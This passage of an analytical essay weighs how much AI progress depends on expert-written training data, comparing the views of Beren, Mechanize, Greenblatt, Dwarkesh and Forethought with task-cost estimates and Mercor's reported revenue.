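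Expert hours matter more after pretraining, when a few thousand good tasks can make a difference. One founder told Barber and Denain that the only limit on the company's revenue was how fast it could produce more tasks of the required quality. Supervisors may be the scarce people at this stage. A researcher at a smaller AI developer said it was hard to find people to oversee the work.

Foody writes that nobody has yet evaluated models on workflows in more than 800 US occupations. Developers may still have private training tasks for some of these jobs, since the figure covers only evaluations. The gaps that Mercor mapped probably reflect what developers expect to earn more than difficulty in hiring, since court clerks, for example, aren't especially hard to find.

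Finally, some knowledge is private or exists only in people's heads. Foody separates knowing how to do a task from knowing how a particular company does it. An experienced lawyer can teach a model to review leases, but only someone at the client's firm knows which clauses the client always refuses.

| What is scarce | Would hiring more experts help? | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Hardly | Better filtering, text written by models |
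| Expert hours | Yes, if someone can check the work | Models that draft tasks for experts to correct |
| Coverage of occupations | Yes, one occupation at a time | Skills that carry over from other fields |
| Private or unwritten knowledge | Only people from that workplace | Company records, models that learn on the job |

### Buying progress one field at a time

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into more computing power and "algorithmic progress", which means everything else. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls that term a bit of a misnomer because it includes better data. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data accounts for a large part of algorithmic progress.

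Beren's main example is Qwen3, a Chinese open model that does far better than the older Llama 2 despite a nearly identical design. Qwen3 was trained on more data, and that data was much closer to the abilities that people test. Llama 2 is probably better on material such as obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests. Beren admits that the argument rests on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence.

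In Beren's account, developers have spent billions of dollars paying people with doctorates and medical degrees to write questions, answers and reasoning for the exact skills they want models to have. Beren compares this to the era of expert systems, when engineers wrote specialists' rules into programs by hand. This made Beren expect human-level AI somewhat later, because covering every human skill this way would be slow and "inordinately expensive".

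The same facts can be read more optimistically. A developer can find a valuable skill that its model lacks, buy tasks that teach it, and add them to the next training run. Repeating this process could eventually cover most jobs, even if models never learn as efficiently as people do.

Enough expert data might cost less than Beren fears. At $1,000 each, a billion dollars would buy a million training tasks, or about 53 for each of the 18,797 work tasks on the US Department of Labor's list. Buying a thousand for each would cost about $19 billion, roughly what OpenAI expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. Many of the listed tasks are physical, though, and developers would have to replace the training tasks as models improved. The total also depends on whether a skill needs 50 examples or 50,000, and nobody knows that for most jobs.

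Beren proposed testing the role of data by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of computing. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a very similar experiment. It used one public model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. A model needed 12 times less computing to match the 2019 baseline with the 2025 data, and 3.7 times less with the 2025 design. Changing both cut the computing needed by a factor of about 15, well short of the 44 that multiplying the two would give, so the separate figures are rough.

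This supports Beren's claim about data but provides little evidence about experts. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. Later collections drew on far more of the web and used trained filters to pick out useful pages. None of the gain came from paying experts to write data, and the experiment didn't cover post-training, where developers use most expert data.

The runs were also small, with the largest using about 30,000 times less computing than GPT-3. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pretraining came from innovations that help more as computing grows. A small experiment would miss much of their value. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* similarly concedes that the main benefit of better designs was probably to make very large training runs possible.

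### What a careful task is worth

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that built RL environments for programming, thought AI developers were buying the wrong kind of data. In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue that cheap labelling was good enough to teach models the basics, but that models now struggle with long projects and the bottleneck is what specialists know from experience.

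Besiroglu and colleagues give the example of an engineer who runs a company's servers. A simple test can show that a system works today. A good environment would also check whether the system keeps running when a part fails, resists attack and handles many more users. They think building such an environment takes full-time specialists who work on it for months, not contractors who work for a few hours at a time. Their view fits the evidence that short, interrupted contracts waste what experts learn about a task, but Mechanize was selling the product it recommended.

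Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, try to work out what such a task is worth. They start from the cost of training on it. They expected a model to produce about 500,000 tokens in one attempt at a task within a year, up from about 100,000 at the time. They priced these at $15 per million, which was what customers paid for output from the model Grok 4. In reinforcement learning the model might make 64 attempts at each task, and the developer might use the task in five training runs:

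- one attempt: 500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50
- one training run: 64 × $7.50 = $480
- the task's lifetime: 5 × $480 = $2,400

If a developer will spend $2,400 on computing for a task, it makes little sense to save a few hundred dollars on the task itself. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues put the sensible minimum to spend on a task at about $500, because with attempts of 100,000 tokens, computing cost only $480 over the task's lifetime. They predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their main models.

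Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agrees with the direction of this argument but thinks it overstates spending on the average environment by a factor of ten or more. Computing costs developers perhaps a third of what they charge customers for it, and they also train on many smaller tasks that need far fewer tokens. Developers can buy more computing quickly, whereas good environments take time to build. Greenblatt therefore expects spending on environments to stay at around a tenth of spending on the computing used to train on them.

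The choice between a $100 task and a $1,000 task shows how much these assumptions matter. The table shows how much more a model must learn from the $1,000 task to justify its price, assuming the developer wants the most learning per dollar spent on the task and computing.

| Assumptions | Lifetime computing per task | How much the $1,000 task must teach, compared with the $100 task |
|---|---|---|
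| Mechanize's figures | $2,400 | 1.4 times as much |
| Computing at a third of the customer price | $800 | 2 times as much |
| The same, with attempts of 100,000 tokens | $160 | 4.5 times as much |

Mechanize's price for computing is right if the developer is short of computing and could sell every spare hour to customers. Greenblatt's is better if the developer can buy more. The case for quality holds under either assumption for long, difficult tasks, since a task that teaches a model to keep a server running could easily be worth two that don't. The case is much weaker for short tasks.

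Actual prices fall between the two positions. The people Barber and Denain interviewed in early 2026, about halfway through the year Mechanize had allowed, mostly reported $200 to $2,000 per task. Prices of $20,000 were rare. Buyers also paid four or five times as much for exclusive use, so some of the price difference reflects secrecy rather than quality. These prices are for tasks bought from suppliers. A developer that also generates many simple tasks automatically would have a much lower average price per task.

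### Could developers do without most of the experts?

More broadly, Greenblatt thinks spending on experts doesn't drive much of AI progress. Greenblatt estimates that progress would be less than 25% slower if each company held its spending on expert-made data at about $100 million a year. What now takes 12 months would then take less than 16.

This estimate depends on separating spending on expert data, such as paying a banker to build a spreadsheet, from spending on research, such as paying a researcher to find out which spreadsheets improve a model. Greenblatt would leave the research spending unchanged. By this definition, most of the gains reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* came from research.

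Greenblatt debated the question with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an August 2026 episode titled *Ryan Greenblatt*. Greenblatt argued that environments had improved since 2024 mainly because developers had learned which ones to build and models now did much of the building. Greenblatt also thinks that removing the last two doublings of expert data would not have made a huge difference, and that much of the labelling people do requires decent general judgment more than knowledge the model lacks.

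That last claim fits ordinary chat better than professional work. Physicians were still better than model judges at noticing what a reply had left out, because of their medical knowledge. But Greenblatt's estimate could be right even if experts are useful. At Mercor's reported average rate of $86 an hour, a hundred million dollars buys more than a million hours, which a developer could use for the cases that models judge worst.

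In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt expected good RL environments to contribute substantially to progress over the next year or two. But Greenblatt argued against expecting a sudden leap once developers obtained them, because developers had been improving their environments all along and existing trends already included the benefit.

### Why teach a model Excel?

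In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh (2025) sees the industry that supplies expert tasks as evidence that the models lack something. People don't rehearse every program they might use before they start work. He argues that teaching models Excel and web browsing in advance is largely pointless if they will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't.

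Dwarkesh describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model to do it. Dwarkesh argues that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist will have another small task tomorrow. A new employee picks up these things from a few corrections, but building a training set for each of them would not be worthwhile.

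On this view, more or better data would help a little, but no set of prepared tasks could cover the fourth kind of shortage. That seems right for knowledge that changes from week to week but less convincing for common skills, since teaching a model to use a spreadsheet once takes less work than having every copy learn it separately. Dwarkesh accepts this for tools such as browsers but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

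Dwarkesh also infers from what developers buy that they don't expect models to start learning well on the job soon. He argues that if developers were about to automate AI research and have the automated researchers solve this problem, they wouldn't need to teach models to make consultants' slides. But a developer may buy slide-making tasks simply because customers will pay for slides this year, so the purchases are weak evidence of what it expects to happen in five years.

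### A brake on AI that improves itself

A narrower question is whether a lack of data would prevent rapid progress after AI systems take over AI research. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that it would slow such progress but not stop it.

Forethought agrees that data limits could significantly delay the point at which AI takes over the research. Developers have plenty of code to train on but little material that shows good research judgment, such as how to choose the next experiment. If skills learned on some tasks don't carry over well to others, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of the job.

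Once models are better than the best people, there would be two new problems. First, developers now improve their data mainly by extracting what skilled people already know. They would then have to produce better examples than any that exist, perhaps by spending much longer thinking about each one. Second, models would invent techniques that no textbook covers. Today's models understand the standard design for language models from millions of human-written explanations and programs, and a handful of AI-written papers about a new technique would be a poor substitute.

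Forethought argues that these problems would slow every step by roughly the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still speeds up. This conclusion depends on the slowdown staying constant. If it compounded, so that the steps took 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 times as long, each would take 18 months and progress would not speed up. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant slowdown, but no one can yet measure it.

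AI would learn the rest of the world's jobs last. Forethought expects that by then AI researchers will have found a method that learns from as few examples as a person needs. Such a method could work across fields even where a trained model can't. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one learning method to master both chess and Go, although a program trained on chess plays Go very badly. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the method would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from.

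Companies might refuse to share such recordings, because a model trained on them could help their competitors. Forethought suggests exclusive deals, in which only the company that supplied the data can use the trained model. It expects competition to lead reluctant companies to agree, and it expects AI to learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year.

The weakest part of Forethought's argument is the efficient learning method. Dwarkesh finds it very implausible that models without a child's basic ability to learn could discover how to give themselves that ability. People have invented machines that do things people can't, so the objection isn't decisive. But Forethought's argument is about what happens after AI can do the research, so Beren and Dwarkesh could still be right about the data developers need now.

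### Do skills carry over from one field to another?

All these positions depend on how much training a model on one profession's work improves it at another's. If skills carry over well, a developer can cover a few fields thoroughly and collect a little data from the rest. If they don't, it has to hire experts in each field, including accountants, actuaries and court clerks.

Greenblatt points out that models improved between GPT-4 and 2026 at work that is hard to check automatically, such as writing essays. But developers were also buying data from poets and other writers during that time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from other fields.

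Small experiments offer cleaner evidence. When Hou and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics, its average score on tasks outside mathematics rose by ten points. But those tasks were short test questions, and a founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks improve other abilities less than some alternatives do. Forethought also describes generalization from reinforcement learning as still fairly limited.

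In the debate, Dwarkesh said that a brilliant young graduate put in charge of negotiating a deal with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt replied that a fast learner would do fairly well after some time practising and talking to people. Greenblatt sees models already moving in this direction. After an hour with a large, unfamiliar program, a model can understand it about as well as a person who has worked on it for a few weeks, but not as well as one who has worked on it for two years.

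If that holds in other fields, models may learn the routine parts of a new job quickly but still need an expert for the parts that take years to learn. Developers would then buy fewer tasks per field, but from more senior people, which is roughly what has happened since 2024.

A developer could measure this directly by training one copy of a model on expert tasks from 20 professions, including insurance, and a second copy on the same tasks without the insurance ones. If the second copy still achieved most of the first copy's improvement on insurance work, Greenblatt's position would look much stronger. If it hardly improved, the developer would know that it had to buy expert data for every field.

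### What developers spend on experts, computing and researchers

*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% came from AI model developers, and Mercor passed roughly two thirds of its revenue on to contractors. Developers therefore paid experts about $370 million through Mercor in those six months.

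The business was growing fast, though one of the growth figures looks wrong. The article says that first-half revenue was 70% higher than a year earlier and also exceeded the total for 2025. Both can be true only if revenue fell sharply in the second half of 2025, so the 70% probably compares the first half with the previous six months. Mercor's chief executive, quoted in 中财网's *Mercor估值飙至200亿美元 AI收入四个月翻倍* (2026), said that the company's annualised revenue (usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) had passed $2 billion by July, twice the figure four months earlier.

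Beren put the revenue of Mercor's competitors Scale AI and Surge AI at around $1 billion each in 2025. Barber and Denain note that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over a year. These sums overlap, because developers buy many of their environments from the data companies.

Developers spend far more on computing than on data. OpenAI's projected $19 billion for research and development in 2026 is about 17 times what all of Mercor's developer customers would pay the company in a year at the first-half rate. Greenblatt guessed that a typical developer spends 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data. Dwarkesh agreed that computing takes the overwhelming share, but he compared data to oil. Oil makes up only about 1.5% of the economy's output, yet the economy would halt without it.

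The comparison with oil shows why spending alone can't settle the dispute. Economists often use a simple formula in which each input's share of spending reflects its importance:

progress = computing^(1 − s) × data^s

Here s is the share of the budget that goes to data. Suppose a developer now spends $1 billion on expert data and cuts this to Greenblatt's $100 million. If it spends 10 times as much on computing as on data, s is 1/11 and progress falls by 19%. If it spends 20 times as much, progress falls by 10%. Greenblatt's estimate of less than 25% roughly matches this formula.

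But the formula assumes that more of one input can make up for less of the other. Erdil and colleagues argue that data and computing work more like a car and its tyres. If a developer needed them in fixed proportions, cutting data by 90% would cut progress by 90%, even if data were a small share of the budget. Greenblatt's figure is probably closer to the truth for modest cuts, since developers can drop the least useful tasks first and reuse old ones. Dwarkesh's could be closer if the supply of data stopped completely.

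Spending on researchers is harder to separate, but one deal suggests the prices. Dina (2026) reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* that in August 2026 Google was in talks with Mechanize, which had about 35 employees, over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion. IT之家 (2026) reported in *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* that by September Google had completed the deal and Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind. The reported sum is more than three times what all of Mercor's contractors earned in the first half of the year.

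In the debate, Dwarkesh cited Google's talks with Mechanize as evidence of what good expert data is worth. 鞭牛士Bianews' *谷歌可能以超15亿美元价格收购AI编码代理公司Mechanize* (2026) reports that the talks covered hiring some of Mechanize's staff and a non-exclusive licence to its technology, at a possible price of more than $1.5 billion. It also reports that Dwarkesh was an investor in the company. The price could equally support Greenblatt's view that the valuable skill is knowing which environments to build, because Mechanize's software engineers were both the experts and the designers.

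### Can models make the next round of data?

If models could build their own training tasks, developers would need fewer experts, whichever side is right about the past. Greenblatt was cautious about this in 2025, estimating in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* that engineers took a few days to build a good new class of environment. To do this mostly alone, a model would need to complete day-long tasks at least 80% of the time, which Greenblatt expected in perhaps three years. A year later, Greenblatt described "huge amounts of AI labor" in building environments, with people still involved.

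Programming suits this approach because setting a problem can be much easier than solving it. A model can insert a subtle bug into working code, much as contractors did for CriticGPT, and another model can be rewarded for finding it. The answer is known in advance because the bug was planted. A model can also reverse a definition in a contract, but it can't easily write a hard question of legal judgment with an answer that is known to be right.

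Models are therefore likely to take over data production first in fields where a program can check the work, which are also the fields that need experts least. Elsewhere, a model that writes both the task and the rubric will pass on its own blind spots, as model judges already do. According to Forethought, training data made entirely by models often works less well with current methods than a mix of model and human data.

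Greenblatt suggested an experiment to Dwarkesh in which Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, would run post-training once with current methods, internet data and very few experts, and once with 2024's methods and a great many experts. Greenblatt expects the first run to do quite well.

The experiment would show how much developers need new expert data, but not how much they rely on expert data already collected. Mythos 5 has learned from years of experts' work, and some of that would carry over into the tasks it wrote. A fairer test would use a model trained without expert data to write the tasks, though such a model might be too weak to write them well.

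### What would count against each view

Each position predicts something that the others don't, so developers' own results could rule some of them out.

| View | An observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Progress depends on how much data developers buy (Beren) | Developers stop buying tasks in a field, and their models keep improving there just as fast |
| Careful tasks repay their price (Mechanize) | For the same total cost, many cheap tasks train a better model than a few careful ones |
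| Spending on experts matters little (Greenblatt) | A developer caps this spending and falls well behind rivals with similar computing and staff |
| Models need to learn on the job (Dwarkesh) | Models trained only in advance take over whole jobs at companies whose data they have never seen |
| Data slows self-improving AI but doesn't stop it (Forethought) | AI takes over the research, and a lack of data makes each improvement take longer than the last |

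Mechanize's claim would be the cheapest to test. A developer could spend the same amount on two sets of tasks, train a small model on each and have experts compare the results without knowing which was which. Developers have probably run versions of this test already, but they have good commercial reasons not to publish the results.

Outsiders mostly see sales figures, which are harder to interpret. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans an office in Asia to win customers, including Chinese model developers. More customers would raise Mercor's revenue even if each one benefited only slightly from the data, because a developer in a close race will pay for a small advantage.

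The type of customer may be more informative than the total. Mercor expects start-ups and large companies to bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028, and model developers to account for less than a third by 2030, according to 茄子. If that happens while general models keep improving, it would suggest that the scarce knowledge increasingly belongs to individual companies. Mercor made the forecast for investors worried about its dependence on a few large customers, so it had reason to be optimistic.
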